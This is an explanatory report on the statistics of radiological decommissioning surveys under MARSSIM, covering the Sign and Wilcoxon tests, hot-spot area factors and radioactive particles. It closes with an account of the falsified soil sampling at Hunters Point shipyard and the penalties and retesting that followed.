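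The critical value is calculated by treating each reading as a coin toss, because if the median concentration in a unit is exactly at the limit, each reading has an even chance of falling below it. Out of 29 readings, 20 or more would fall below the limit about 3 percent of the time, and 19 or more about 7 percent of the time. With alpha at 5 percent, the critical value is therefore 19, and a unit needs at least 20 readings below the limit to pass.

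### The Wilcoxon Rank Sum test

For the Wilcoxon test, the surveyor first adds the limit to every reading from the reference area. The adjusted readings represent the reference area as if it were contaminated exactly up to the limit. The surveyor then ranks the adjusted readings and the survey unit's readings together, giving the lowest reading rank 1. Tied readings each get the average of their ranks.

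If the survey unit is well below the limit, its readings get the low ranks and the adjusted reference readings get the high ones. The surveyor adds up the reference ranks, and the unit passes if the sum exceeds a critical value. With ten readings from each area, the 20 ranks add up to 210. The reference sum would be about 105, half the total, for a unit exactly at the limit, and 155 if every adjusted reference reading were higher than every survey unit reading. At an alpha of 5 percent, the critical value is 127.

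### How many measurements

Each formula uses the probability that a single comparison comes out in the licensee's favor when the unit is at the lower bound of the gray region. For the Sign test, pₛ is the chance that one reading falls below the limit. For the Wilcoxon test, pᵣ is the chance that one reading from the survey unit is lower than one adjusted reading from the reference area. If the readings follow a bell curve, both probabilities depend only on the relative shift. The formulas are:

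Sign test: N = (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ [4 × (pₛ − 0.5)²]

Wilcoxon test: N = (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ [3 × (pᵣ − 0.5)²]

Here z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve for alpha and beta, and both are 1.645 for error rates of 5 percent. In the Sign test, N is the number of readings in the survey unit. In the Wilcoxon test, N is the total number of readings for both areas, with half taken in each.

At a relative shift of 1, pₛ is 0.841 and pᵣ is 0.760. The Sign test needs 23.2 readings, which planners round up to 24, and the Wilcoxon test needs 53.3, or about 27 in each area. Planners add 20 percent to protect the test's power in case readings are lost or the scatter is larger than expected. That brings the Sign test to 29 readings, which is enough even if the standard deviation is about 11 percent higher than planned.

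The figures in this table come from EPA's *Statistical Tables and Procedures*. They assume error rates of 5 percent and include the allowance.

| Relative shift | Sign test: readings in the survey unit | Wilcoxon test: readings in each area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,048 | 2,726 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 114 |
| 1 | 29 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 |

Stricter error rates require more readings. At a relative shift of 1, the Sign test needs 57 readings if alpha and beta are both 1 percent, and 18 if they are both 10 percent.

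The numbers level off at high relative shifts because a test that ignores the size of each difference always needs several readings. At an alpha of 5 percent, four readings below the limit are not enough, since a fair coin gives four heads in a row one time in 16, or about 6 percent. Five would be enough in principle. The formula never gives fewer than 14 because its bell-curve approximation overstates the number needed for very clean units, and because of the allowance.

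Poor instruments increase the number of measurements a survey needs. In the draft of Revision 2, the NRC and its partner agencies noted that readings below the minimum detectable concentration tend to vary a lot, which raises the standard deviation. If noise raised the standard deviation of readings from a field from 100 to 125 becquerels per kilogram while the gray region stayed 100 wide, the relative shift would fall from 1 to 0.8. The Sign test would then need 40 soil samples instead of 29.

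Small users can skip the calculation. If a laboratory or clinic has handled only sealed sources that never leaked, short-lived materials that have since decayed, or very small quantities, the NRC and the other agencies let it take 30 measurements in each survey unit and reference area. That number corresponds roughly to a relative shift of 1.

Buildings with several surface materials can need far more measurements than the table gives. Brick, tile and concrete have different backgrounds, so mixing them in one survey unit increases the scatter in the readings. PNNL's *MARSSIM Building Surfaces Gross Activity Design* recommends considering paired measurements, in which the surveyor corrects each reading for the background of the material beneath it, then runs a Sign test on the results.

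### Why the agencies chose tests based on ranks

Surveyors usually compare an average with a limit using Student's t-test. They divide the difference between the average and the limit by the uncertainty of the average, which depends on the standard deviation of the readings. The test is exact if the readings follow a bell curve, but contamination readings often do not, because most of a floor may be nearly clean while a few spots are much dirtier.

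Earlier surveys relied on methods that assume the data follow a particular distribution. The owner of Fort St. Vrain, a reactor in Colorado, used them for its final status surveys. Longmire (1998), in *Nonparametric statistical methods applied to the final status decommissioning survey*, later used the plant's concrete reactor vessel to examine whether methods without that assumption would be appropriate. Gogolak, Powers and Huffert (1998) set out such methods for the NRC in *A Nonparametric Statistical Methodology*.

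MARSSIM's *Interpretation of Survey Results* (2000) recommends the Sign and Wilcoxon tests, citing 1993 computer simulations by Hardin and Gilbert in which these tests led to the correct decision about the mean more often than the t-test did, even with skewed data. The agencies accepted that the t-test has more power when the readings follow a bell curve, and they allowed licensees to use any test whose assumptions fit the data.

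The nine readings from the introduction to the statistics show how a t-test and the Sign test can disagree. The readings were 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of about 12. If the limit is 15, the mean is little more than half the limit, but the reading of 40 makes the average so uncertain that the unit fails a t-test at an alpha of 5 percent. The unit passes the Sign test because eight of the nine readings are below the limit and the critical value is 7. The Sign test treats a reading of 40 exactly like a reading of 16, which is helpful if the 40 is a freak result but worrying if it means that the crew missed other contaminated spots.

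Ignoring the size of the differences also means the Sign test needs more readings. At a relative shift of 1, it needs 24 before the allowance, while a test of the average on bell-curve data needs about 11. The agencies wrote that with many measurements the t-test is not a great deal more powerful. The formulas support this for the Wilcoxon test, which needs only about 5 percent more readings than a t-test at a relative shift of 0.1, but the Sign test needs almost 60 percent more.

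Most of the more recent simulations come from South Korea, where reactors are beginning to reach decommissioning. Sohn and Hong (2021), in *Monte Carlo simulation for verification of nonparametric tests*, drew random samples from simulated sites in 81 cases. They rated the performance of the Sign test at 100 percent and that of the Wilcoxon test at 98.8 percent, apparently all but one of the cases. Sohn and Hong work for the company that runs the country's reactors, though others could easily repeat the simulation. A greater limitation is that all 81 cases used normally distributed contamination, which doesn't require a rank-based test.

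*Novel approach to predicting the release probability* (2022) evaluates the Sign test on samples from five distributions. The rate of wrongful releases stayed within the planned alpha for all five, but the rate at which clean units failed sometimes exceeded the planned beta for three. One of those three was the lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values and is common in soil. A licensee with skewed contamination may therefore need more samples than the formula gives.

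### What the tests assume

Both tests assume that the readings are independent. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the distributions of readings from the two areas have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Surveyors check this by plotting histograms and comparing standard deviations. If a histogram has two peaks, the unit may contain a contaminated patch or two materials with different backgrounds.

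A map of the readings can reveal problems that their values alone do not. MARSSIM gives an example in which the same 20 readings, with an average of 83.5 and a standard deviation of 5.7, are placed on two maps of a rectangular unit. On one map the values are thoroughly mixed, and on the other they fall from left to right. Each test would give the same result for both maps, because neither test uses the location of a reading. But on the second map something is making the readings higher on the left, and the surveyor has to find out whether it is contamination or a change in the background.

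### When the median and the mean differ

The dose depends on the mean, but PNNL explains that the Sign test tests the median, and tests the mean only approximately when the data are skewed. Suppose the limit for the nine readings above is 6 instead of 15. One reading equals the limit and is dropped. Seven of the other eight are below the limit, which is more than the critical value of 6 for eight readings, so the unit passes the Sign test even though its mean of 8 is above the limit.

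The agencies closed this gap by failing any unit whose average reading, minus background where necessary, is above the limit, whatever the test result. They also let surveyors skip the test when every reading is below the limit, because the unit would always pass if it had enough readings (at least five when alpha is 5 percent). Surveyors therefore need the test only when the average is below the limit but some readings are above it.

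The rule about the average is weaker than it looks, because it has no margin for error. For example, a unit's mean could be exactly at the limit, with lognormal contamination skewed enough that the mean is 1.65 times the median. About 69 percent of its readings will then fall below the limit. With 29 readings, the unit has nearly a 60 percent chance of passing the Sign test instead of the intended 5 percent. Taking more readings raises that chance, because the test is then more likely to detect that the median is below the limit. The rule catches the unit only when the average of the readings is above the limit, which happens in slightly fewer than half of such surveys.

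This seems hard to reconcile with the agencies' statement that the tests approximate a test of the mean well, or with the Korean finding that wrongful releases stayed within alpha for every distribution. The results probably depend on how skewed the data are and on whether the unit is judged by its median or its mean. The Sign test controls alpha for the median whatever the distribution. The agencies suggest taking logarithms to make skewed data more symmetric, but this cannot change the result of a Sign test, because a reading below the limit still has a logarithm below the logarithm of the limit.

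The agencies' better defense is that strong skew usually comes from a few small contaminated areas, which crews search for separately by scanning. That defense is less convincing for contaminants that scanners barely detect, such as thorium-230 in soil. For those, a licensee with enough samples could reasonably run a t-test as well. The average of many readings follows a bell curve fairly closely even when the readings themselves do not, so a t-test of the mean becomes more reliable with more samples.

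### The unit at the source factory

The Class 1 unit that failed at the source factory shows the whole calculation. Its limit of 8,300 becquerels per square meter equals about 5,000 decays a minute per 100 square centimeters. The probe covered 126 square centimeters and registered 30 percent of the decays beneath it, so a surface at the limit would add 5,000 × 1.26 × 0.30 = 1,890 counts a minute. The planners rounded this to 1,900.

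They put the lower bound of the gray region at half the limit, or 950 counts a minute. Earlier surveys suggested a standard deviation of 235 in the unit and less in the reference area, and the planners used the larger figure. The relative shift was therefore (1,900 − 950) ÷ 235, or 4.0, which makes pᵣ almost exactly 1. With alpha and beta at 5 percent:

N = (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ [3 × (1 − 0.5)²] ≈ 14.4

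Adding 20 percent and rounding up gave 18 readings, nine in each area. In the final appendices, the NRC and its partners note that planners ordinarily cap the relative shift at 3, which would give ten in each area. The crew took ten anyway because of where the grid points fell.

All 12 concrete units inside the building shared one reference area, which reduced the planned number of readings from 216 to 117. Sharing it also means that any error in the measured background affects all 12 units in the same direction. The risk was small here because the average of the ten reference readings was uncertain by only about 18 counts a minute, or 1 percent of the limit.

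The table gives the 20 readings in counts per minute, sorted within each area, with their ranks in the combined list.

| Reference reading | With 1,900 added | Rank | Survey unit reading | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 2,102 | 3 | 1,784 | 1 |
| 227 | 2,127 | 4 | 2,067 | 2 |
| 246 | 2,146 | 5 | 2,150 | 6 |
| 265 | 2,165 | 7 | 2,174 | 8 |
| 284 | 2,184 | 9.5 | 2,197 | 12 |
| 284 | 2,184 | 9.5 | 2,209 | 13 |
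| 290 | 2,190 | 11 | 2,221 | 14 |
| 334 | 2,234 | 15 | 2,244 | 16 |
| 359 | 2,259 | 17 | 2,303 | 19 |
| 378 | 2,278 | 18 | 2,504 | 20 |
| **Sum** | | **99** | | **111** |

The reference ranks add up to 99, well short of the critical value of 127, so the unit failed.

These figures come from the agencies' data tables. The accompanying text also gives a mean of 2,433 for the survey unit and a standard deviation of 15.4, which conflict with the 2,185 and 182 in the tables. The conflicting figures are probably left over from earlier versions of the example. The wrong standard deviation also affects the agencies' check of the survey's power. They conclude that a unit with more than about 170 counts above background would almost always fail, which cannot be right when the limit is 1,900.

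The survey unit averaged 2,185 counts a minute and the reference area 287, a difference of 1,898. That is two counts below the rounded limit of 1,900 and eight above the unrounded 1,890. Because the readings vary, the difference is uncertain by about 60 counts, so the true difference could easily be on either side of the limit.

Scenario A makes the licensee prove that a unit is below the limit, so a unit exactly at the limit has only a 5 percent chance of passing. If every reading in this unit had been 75 counts (about 4 percent of the limit) lower, the reference ranks would have added up to 128.5 and the unit would have passed.

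The data do not quite meet the assumptions of the Wilcoxon test, because readings in the survey unit scatter about three times as widely as those in the reference area. With ten readings from each, the effect is small, raising the chance of releasing a unit exactly at the limit from about 4.5 percent to just under 6 percent on a bell-curve approximation.

The agencies concluded that the unit failed because of its contamination rather than because the survey was too weak, and the correct standard deviation supports that conclusion. With the scatter the crew observed, a unit at half the limit would almost always have passed, and one 10 percent below the limit would have passed nearly nine times in ten.

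### What the owner can do after a failure

When a unit fails, the licensee first has to find out why. If the scatter was larger than planned, the survey may have had too little power to pass a clean unit, and taking more samples makes sense. MARSSIM says that a resurvey may be needed if the licensee cannot show that the survey met its objectives, and it recommends overestimating the scatter during planning to avoid this.

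If a unit fails the statistical test, the licensee may want to keep the first set of readings and add a second. *Advanced MARSSIM Topics* (Abelquist, 2006), a set of slides for health physicists, includes this method, called double sampling. The second chance increases the probability of a wrongful release. If a crew doubles the number of readings after a failure and tests the combined data at 5 percent again, a unit exactly at the limit has about an 8 percent chance of passing one of the two tests. Testing at about 3 percent each time would bring the total back to 5 percent. If the licensee kept taking fresh sets of readings and testing each at 5 percent, a unit at the limit would have a better than even chance of being released by the 14th attempt. The regulator therefore has good reason to insist that any second round be in the plan from the start.

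For the unit at the source factory, the obvious remedy is more cleaning. Afterward, the crew should measure the whole unit again from a new random starting point. Cleaning around the highest readings and repeating only those measurements would take less work, but it would bias the average. The reading of 2,504, for example, was probably high partly by chance, so a second reading at the same spot would tend to be lower even if nobody had cleaned it.

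Waiting might also work, if the regulator allowed the delay. Cobalt-60 loses about 12 percent of its activity in a year, which would reduce the unit's average from 1,898 to about 1,660 counts a minute above background. A repeat survey would then probably pass. The same reduction would take more than five years for cesium-137 and thousands of years for plutonium-239.

If neither cleaning nor waiting is practical, the licensee can ask for restricted release or revise the dose model, for example by replacing screening values with a site-specific model. The regulator should look carefully at a request to revise the model after a failed survey. At the source factory, raising the limit by 4 percent would have released the unit without any work on the floor. Because a dose model may be uncertain by a factor of two, a licensee could find a plausible reason for a change of that size.

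## Finding small areas of high contamination

A unit can pass the Sign or Wilcoxon test even if it contains a small patch of highly contaminated soil. Suppose a Class 1 field of 2,000 square meters has a wide-area limit of 250 becquerels per kilogram of cesium-137. The soil contains 50 becquerels per kilogram, except in a 20-square-meter patch where an old leak left 5,000, twenty times the limit. The field averages about 100. If the crew takes 29 evenly spaced samples, there is a 71 percent chance that none comes from the patch, in which case the field passes. It also passes if one sample comes from the patch, because the other 28 are below the limit and the average of all 29 is about 220.

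A resident who spent all their time at home over that patch could receive more than 200 millirem a year, over eight times the NRC's limit. Surveyors therefore separately compare individual readings with a hot-spot limit, a check called the elevated measurement comparison.

### Why a small patch may hold a higher concentration

A small patch of soil can have a higher concentration of contamination than a large field and still give the same dose. A person in the middle of the field receives gamma rays from soil many meters away in every direction, while a person in the middle of the patch receives them only from the soil nearby. A small patch also contaminates less food, since a patch that covers a tenth of a vegetable garden contaminates about a tenth of the harvest.

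The area factor expresses how much higher. NukeWorker's *MARSSIM Definitions*, a glossary on a website for nuclear workers, gives the relation as

hot-spot limit = wide-area limit × area factor

MARSSIM's symbol for the hot-spot limit is DCGLEMC, after the elevated measurement comparison.

Simple geometry gives a rough area factor for gamma rays. If the contamination goes deep and the air absorbs little, the dose is proportional to how much of the view downward the patch fills. For a point one meter above the center of a circular patch with a radius of r meters, that share is

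1 − 1 ÷ √(1 + r²)

A patch of 20 square meters has a radius of about 2.5 meters and fills 63 percent of the view, so its area factor for direct radiation is 1 ÷ 0.63, or 1.6.

For each becquerel per kilogram, the resident in the earlier dose example received 0.06 mrem a year directly and 0.04 mrem through home-grown food. Suppose the garden measures 200 square meters, and the modeler cautiously assumes the resident is always over the middle of the patch. The dose from the patch is then 0.06 × 0.63 + 0.04 × 0.1, or about 0.042 mrem, instead of 0.1. The combined area factor is 2.4, and the hot-spot limit is about 600 becquerels per kilogram.

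| Patch (m²) | Area factor, direct radiation only | Area factor, food only | Area factor, both | Hot-spot limit (Bq/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 200 | 12.6 | 3,100 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 20 | 3.1 | 770 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 10 | 2.4 | 600 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 360 |

### Spacing the measurements

Nobody knows in advance how large a hidden patch might be, so planners work from the gaps in their own measurement grid. They take the number of measurements, n, that the statistical test requires and spread them over the unit's area, A, in a triangular pattern with the spacing

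L = √(A ÷ (0.866 × n))

Each point in such a pattern has an area of 0.866 × L² to itself. Planners find the hot-spot limit for a patch of that size and compare it with the scan MDC, the lowest concentration that a surveyor with a moving detector will reliably notice. A larger patch would probably contain a grid point, and a smaller one has a higher limit, so the scan can more easily find a patch that exceeds it.

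If the scan MDC is below the hot-spot limit, the grid is dense enough. Otherwise, planners divide the scan MDC by the wide-area limit to get the area factor they need. They look up the patch size with this factor, divide the unit's area by it to get the new number of measurements, and recalculate the spacing.

At the source factory, the measurement points were 4 meters apart, so each covered 13.9 square meters. For a patch of that size, the NRC and its partner agencies give a hot-spot limit of 2,700 counts a minute above background. The wide-area limit was 1,900, so the area factor was 1.4. The hot-spot limit was equivalent to about 11,800 becquerels per square meter. This was roughly twice the scan MDC of the less sensitive instrument, so the planners needed no extra measurements.

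The field in the opening example comes closer to failing this check. With 29 samples, there is one sample per 69 square meters, and the hot-spot limit for a patch of that size is about 410 becquerels per kilogram. The smaller of the two sodium iodide crystals described earlier has a scan MDC of 385 becquerels per kilogram, which is just low enough to pass.

Suppose the contamination varies less from spot to spot, so that the relative shift is 1.5 instead of 1 and the Sign test needs only 18 samples. Each sample then covers 111 square meters, and the hot-spot limit falls to about 350, below the crystal's scan MDC of 385. The planners need an area factor of 385 ÷ 250, or 1.54, which corresponds to a patch of about 82 square meters. Dividing 2,000 by 82 and rounding up gives 25 samples, spaced 9.6 meters apart instead of 11.3. The planners could also keep the 18 samples and use the larger crystal,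 whose scan MDC of 237 is below even the wide-area limit.

Contaminants that scanners barely detect can require far more samples. The EPA Science Advisory Board's review of the draft discussed a technetium-99 example in which the Sign test needed 15 laboratory samples and the agencies raised the number to 45 to allow for hot spots. The board complained that the agencies had not shown how they reached 45. Thorium-230 could require even more samples. If its wide-area limit were 500 becquerels per kilogram, the larger crystal's scan MDC of 78,400 would require an area factor of 157. If the dose were also proportional to the size of the patch, a field of 2,000 square meters would need about 157 samples.

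The arithmetic is easy to get wrong when planners round the spacing. In another of the draft's examples, the agencies correctly gave 86.6 square meters as the area for a 10-meter triangular grid. The board asked them to change it to 99.7, which fits a spacing of 10.7 meters.

### The chance of missing a spot

A table in the final appendices gives the probability that every point of a triangular grid misses a spot of a given size and shape. The figures below are for circular spots and the factory's 4-meter grid.

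| Radius of spot (m) | Area (m²) | Chance that the grid misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 1.6 | 8.0 | 42% |
| 2.0 | 12.6 | 9% |
| 2.2 | 15.2 | 1% |

For the smaller spots, the chance of a hit is the spot's area divided by the floor area per measurement point. A spot with a radius of 1 meter covers 3.1 of 13.9 square meters, so the grid has a 23 percent chance of hitting it. To reduce the chance of missing it from 77 to 9 percent, the crew would have to halve the spacing and take about 40 measurements instead of 10. Scanning the whole floor is usually much cheaper.

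The agencies' table is easy to misuse. The agencies treat each spot as an ellipse and define its size, L, as the length of the long axis, but the areas they list are correct only if L is half that length, which for a circle is the radius. If a spot is 2 meters across and the sampling points are 4 meters apart, a planner who followed the printed definition would look up a ratio of 2 ÷ 4 and find a 9 percent chance of missing the spot. The correct ratio, 1 ÷ 4, gives a 77 percent chance.

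Long, narrow spots are easier to miss than round ones, and leaks often create them by following a pipe or a crack in the floor. The 4-meter grid has about a 4 percent chance of missing a circular spot of 13.9 square meters, but a 21 percent chance of missing an ellipse with the same area that is 7.7 meters long and 2.3 meters wide.

The EPA Science Advisory Board also wanted the agencies to explain the choice between triangular and rectangular grids. A triangular grid is clearly better than a square one for finding hot spots because, with the same number of points, the largest circular spot that a square grid can miss has about 30 percent more area.

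EPA warned in an archived page, *Frequent Technical Questions*, that if the scan also misses a patch, the unit may be released with a dose above the criterion. The agency added that a scan able to detect the hot-spot limit can "greatly reduce or eliminate" the chance of missing a patch. "Eliminate" is too strong, because such a scan can still miss contamination at that limit, though it is much less likely to miss a patch several times more concentrated.

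### Following up a high reading

When a reading reaches an investigation level, the crew must find out what caused it. Under MARSSIM, the levels depend on what surveyors expected to find in each class.

| Class | Fixed measurement or soil sample | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above the hot-spot limit, or above the wide-area limit and unusually high for the unit | Above the hot-spot limit |
| 2 | Above the wide-area limit | Above the wide-area limit, or any detection if the scan MDC is higher than that |
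| 3 | Above a chosen fraction of the wide-area limit | Same as Class 2 |

In Class 1, surveyors expect some readings above the wide-area limit, so such a reading alone is no surprise.

None of the ten readings in the factory's failed unit reached the hot-spot limit. The highest was 2,504 counts a minute, or about 2,220 above background. Unlike in the field, contamination in the unit was spread fairly evenly, at about the wide-area limit.

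The NRC and the other agencies also looked for readings more than three standard deviations from the unit's mean and found none. They could not have found any, because a single extreme reading also raises the standard deviation, and in a set of ten, no reading can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. This check can find such a reading only if the unit has at least 11 readings or the standard deviation comes from other data.

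When a reading exceeds its investigation level, the crew repeats it to rule out a mistake, then scans outward to find the edges of the patch and takes more measurements inside them. The surveyors can now replace the hot-spot limit they used in planning, which assumed a patch as large as the area around one grid point, with the limit for the patch's real size. They also have to count the dose from the rest of the unit, which they do with a version of the unity rule:

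δ ÷ wide-area limit + (average in patch − δ) ÷ hot-spot limit ≤ 1

Here δ is the average concentration in the survey unit. For the field in the opening example, the sum is 100/250 + 4,900/600, or about 8.6, so the field fails.

A less contaminated patch can pass. Suppose one sample from a similar field contains 700 becquerels per kilogram, above the planning limit of 410. The crew finds that the patch covers 10 square meters and averages 500, and the unit averages 100. The hot-spot limit for 10 square meters is 770, so the sum is 100/250 + (500 − 100)/770, or 0.92. The licensee could leave the patch in place. However, digging it out to a depth of 15 centimeters would produce only 1.5 cubic meters of soil and might be cheaper than defending the calculation to the regulator.

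If a unit has several patches, surveyors add a term for each. Two patches of 20 square meters, each averaging 350, in a field that averages 100 give 0.4 + 0.42 + 0.42, or 1.24. That corresponds to 31 mrem a year, so the field fails. With only one of the patches, the total would be 0.82 and the field would pass. But a person can't be over both patches at once, so if they are at opposite ends of the field, a resident living over one would receive only about 20 mrem a year.

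The EPA Science Advisory Board recognized that the rule overestimates the dose in such cases but still advised the agencies to keep it, because it preferred an overestimate to a simpler, weaker rule that might allow the release of a contaminated site. Where a suitable model exists, the Board would also let licensees calculate the dose from the actual pattern of contamination. This seems a sensible compromise, because the simple sum is enough for most units and a licensee who narrowly fails it can do the better calculation.

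### How much the area factor depends on the dose model

The area factor comes from the same kind of model as the wide-area limit, so an error in the exposure scenario can affect the hot-spot limit twice. In the table of area factors above, a 10-square-meter patch has a factor of 2 if all the dose comes directly from the soil and 20 if it all comes from food. Strontium-90 reaches people mostly through food and water, so a licensee who applied its area factor to a patch of cobalt-60 could leave several times too much cobalt-60 in the ground.

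The result also depends on assumptions that soil measurements can't check. If the modeler assumed a garden of 1,000 square meters instead of 200, the food-only factor for the same patch would rise from 20 to 100. Food grown on the patch would make up a smaller share of the family's diet, so the licensee could leave a higher concentration there. A family with a small vegetable bed on the patch would then have less protection.

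Earlier editions of MARSSIM included tables of example area factors, which a planner might copy without checking that the assumptions fit the site. The EPA Science Advisory Board found the draft's use of the term "area factor" confusing and wanted the agencies to drop it. The board suggested referring to the ratio of the two limits instead, and stressing that the hot-spot limit should come from modeling or calculations specific to the site. In the factory example in the final appendices, the agencies state the hot-spot limit directly and do not use the term.

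Changing the name may discourage people from treating the factor as a property of the radionuclide, although it will not make the model more accurate. The regulator can also ask the licensee for the assumptions behind the factor before the survey, when the licensee does not yet know whether a higher factor would let a failed unit pass.

### Discrete radioactive particles

The smallest and most intense hot spots are single particles. *Contamination Control, Radiological Survey, and Dose Modeling Considerations to Support License Termination* (Chapman, Caponi and colleagues, 2024), a draft guidance document for the NRC, describes them as small objects that have relatively high activity and generally do not dissolve in water. They range from microscopic grains to pieces several centimeters across. Some are fragments of damaged reactor fuel, and others are metal cuttings or concrete chips left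 when workers saw up a reactor vessel and the shield around it.

An area factor makes no sense for a particle. Extending the calculation for cesium-137 to a patch of one square millimeter gives a factor of about ten million and a hot-spot limit of more than two billion becquerels per kilogram. The calculation covers only the dose to someone standing a meter above the patch, and a grain at that concentration would hardly affect them. But a person could inhale or swallow the grain or get it on their skin, and Chapman and colleagues note that someone might pick up a larger piece and carry it in a pocket. The usual dose codes, such as RESRAD, cannot normally handle particles either, because they model material that spreads through soil, water and plants.

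Particles are also hard to survey. The EPA Science Advisory Board explained that their radiation can be stronger in some directions than in others, so a scan can easily miss them. They may also pick up an electrostatic charge and move, so an area that scans clean one day may not be clean a few days later. The board considered finding one particle a strong sign that there are others, and wanted crews to remove particles soon after finding them.

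The agencies excluded particle surveys from Revision 2, as EPA (2021) announced. The board agreed that surveyors should not use the elevated measurement comparison for particles, but called the draft's treatment of them inadequate. It doubted that the rule of thumb for recognizing such cases would be practical. It also wanted the agencies to describe the distinct health risks and explain how particles affect the choice and use of instruments.

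The NRC has tried to fill the gap separately from its 2022 decommissioning guidance because the public comments on particles were too difficult to resolve in time, according to its *What's New in Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities*. The agency held a workshop in November 2022, commissioned reports on detecting particles and estimating their doses, and published the draft by Chapman and colleagues in September 2024.

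In that draft, Chapman and colleagues consider how likely it is that particles remain undetected and what dose one could give to someone who came across it, rather than the average concentration. They ask licensees to make reasonable efforts to ensure that no remaining particle could push a person's dose above the limits. They state the sensitivity of a scan as the activity of a single particle rather than a concentration, and their example assumes a surveyor moving at a quarter of a meter per second, half the speed in EPA's example for soil. They also want licensees to look for particles well before the final status survey, because finding one during that survey is likely to add cost and may delay the end of the license.

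In a December 2024 document for the NRC, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said that the agency's guidance did not satisfactorily address several subjects, including how to "survey and account for" particles. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance related to Materials, Decommissioning, and Associated Environmental Management* still lists the particle guidance as a draft. Excluding particles from MARSSIM was right, because its limits and grids do not suit them, but it means that a licensee who finds one has no settled method for showing that the site is clean, and NRC staff have handled each past case individually.

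## How surveys fail and how the failures are caught

The error rates in a survey plan hold only if each soil sample came from the place on its label, the instruments read correctly, and the method can detect the kind of contamination present. If any of these conditions fails, a contaminated unit can pass even if the statistics are correct.

### Falsified soil samples at Hunters Point

Hunters Point is a former naval shipyard of about 500 acres in San Francisco. According to *Radiation Problems Multiply for San Francisco's Hunters Point*, a press release from the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), the Navy took ships there for decontamination after hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. It also ran a radiological laboratory on the site until 1969. The yard became a Superfund site in 1989, and the Navy has to clean the land before developers can build on it.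 The Navy hired the engineering firm Tetra Tech EC to remove radioactive soil and survey what was left.

According to a summary by the local news site Hoodline (2016), one former Tetra Tech employee told a television station about orders to swap suspect soil samples for clean ones, dump suspect soil into open trenches, sign false documents and tamper with computer data on radiation levels. Other workers said they lost their jobs for reporting violations to regulators. Peoples Gazette's *Tetra Tech to pay $57 million over falsifying soil test results* (2026) reports that the government later alleged the company had also manipulated its database of scan results and misrepresented where the scans came from.

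If a crew takes all 29 samples for a contaminated unit from a pile of clean soil, all 29 readings fall below the limit and the unit passes every time, whatever alpha was chosen. The laboratory has no reason to object, because it correctly measures the soil it receives.

Substituted soil can still be detectable in the data, because soil from one pile tends to be more uniform than soil from all over a field. Suppose natural radium levels in a trench have a standard deviation of 8 becquerels per kilogram, and a contractor reports 18 samples with a standard deviation of only 3. If the natural levels follow a bell curve, results that uniform would occur by chance about once in 75,000 surveys. The release test does not include this check, so someone has to think to run it separately.

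Accounts differ on who discovered the falsification and when. The U.S. Navy (2018) said it discovered the falsification through its normal review procedures. But workers had been alleging falsified data since 2010, according to PEER's account in SFBay's *Company accused of faking Hunters Point cleanup agrees to pay for retesting*, and Mission Local (2026) dates the discovery to 2013. The Navy's reviewers may well have noticed odd results on their own, but their first estimate of the damage was much too low. In September 2017 the Navy judged that 15 percent of the soil samples from one parcel of land, Parcel B, and 49 percent of those from Parcel G needed retesting.

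EPA reviewed the data from the same two parcels and found between 90 and 97 percent of the samples "neither reliable nor defensible", as quoted by PEER. A second EPA review covered parcels that the city already owned. The Navy had flagged 61 percent of the survey units there, and PEER (2018) reported that EPA's team, which included geologists and statisticians, questioned another 32 percent. Only 6 percent had no signs of falsification.

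The problems went beyond swapped soil. FoundSF's *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap at Hunters Point* quotes a December 2017 letter in which an EPA official told the Navy that the data also pointed to inadequate scans and a missing chain of custody, the signed record of everyone who has handled a sample. The Navy then examined Tetra Tech's surveys of 28 buildings and decided that it could not use them. PEER lists improper scan speeds in nearly all survey units, among other flaws. Moving four times too fast doubles the scan MDC, so a small crystal that should detect cesium-137 at 385 becquerels per kilogram can detect it only at about 770 or above.

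EPA's percentages describe the quality of the survey data and give little information about the soil. A unit with falsified samples may be clean, but nobody can tell from the data. The statistics became useful at Hunters Point only after people outside the company, and then outside the Navy, used them to check whether the readings were real. The Navy had chosen the contractor and would have to pay for delays, which may help explain why its first estimate was so much lower than EPA's.

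### Penalties and retesting

Two Tetra Tech supervisors, Stephen Rolfe and Justin Hubbard, each received eight months in federal prison in 2018. The federal government also joined three whistleblower lawsuits, according to the Justice Department's *United States Joins Lawsuits Against Tetra Tech EC Inc. Alleging False Claims*. Judge James Donato rejected a $57 million settlement of these claims in November 2025 (Lotshaw, *Calif. Judge Rejects $57M Deal On Former Navy Site's Cleanup*, 2025). He approved one for the same amount in August 2026, nearly 13 years after the first whistleblowers sued. The whistleblowers receive 21 percent of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge approves $57M Tetra Tech False Claims Act settlement* (2026). Mission Local reports that this share, almost $12 million, will go to seven former workers.

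Tetra Tech also agreed to pay $40 million toward Superfund cleanup costs, bringing the total to $97 million (Maxwell, 2026, *Former Navy Contractor to Pay $97 Million Settlement Over Hunters Point Shipyard*). Earlier in August, Donato ruled that the company was not liable for the economic losses of more than 300 homeowners on Parcel A, the only finished residential part of the redevelopment (Maxwell, 2026, *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard*).

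ENR's *Radioactive Soil Scandal Continues at Former San Francisco Naval Shipyard* reported that the Navy agreed to retest all of the contractor's soil samples from the two parcels that EPA had reviewed first. The extent of the retesting is still disputed. In July 2024 the community group Greenaction (2024) gave notice that it would sue to enforce work plans that it said require the Navy to retest 100 percent of Tetra Tech's work. Retesting also comes too late for soil that trucks had already taken off the site as clean.

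The Navy was still finding radioactive material in spring 2026, and Mission Local expects that the cleanup could take another decade. *'Rogue Employee' Linked to Unauthorized Radiological Cache at US Navy Shipyard* (Eastman, 2026), a June 2026 post on a conservative blog, described about 200 radioactive items, including uranium and thorium samples, in a locked cabinet. Finds like these do not show how much contamination the false samples hid, and even an honest soil survey would not have found the cabinet.

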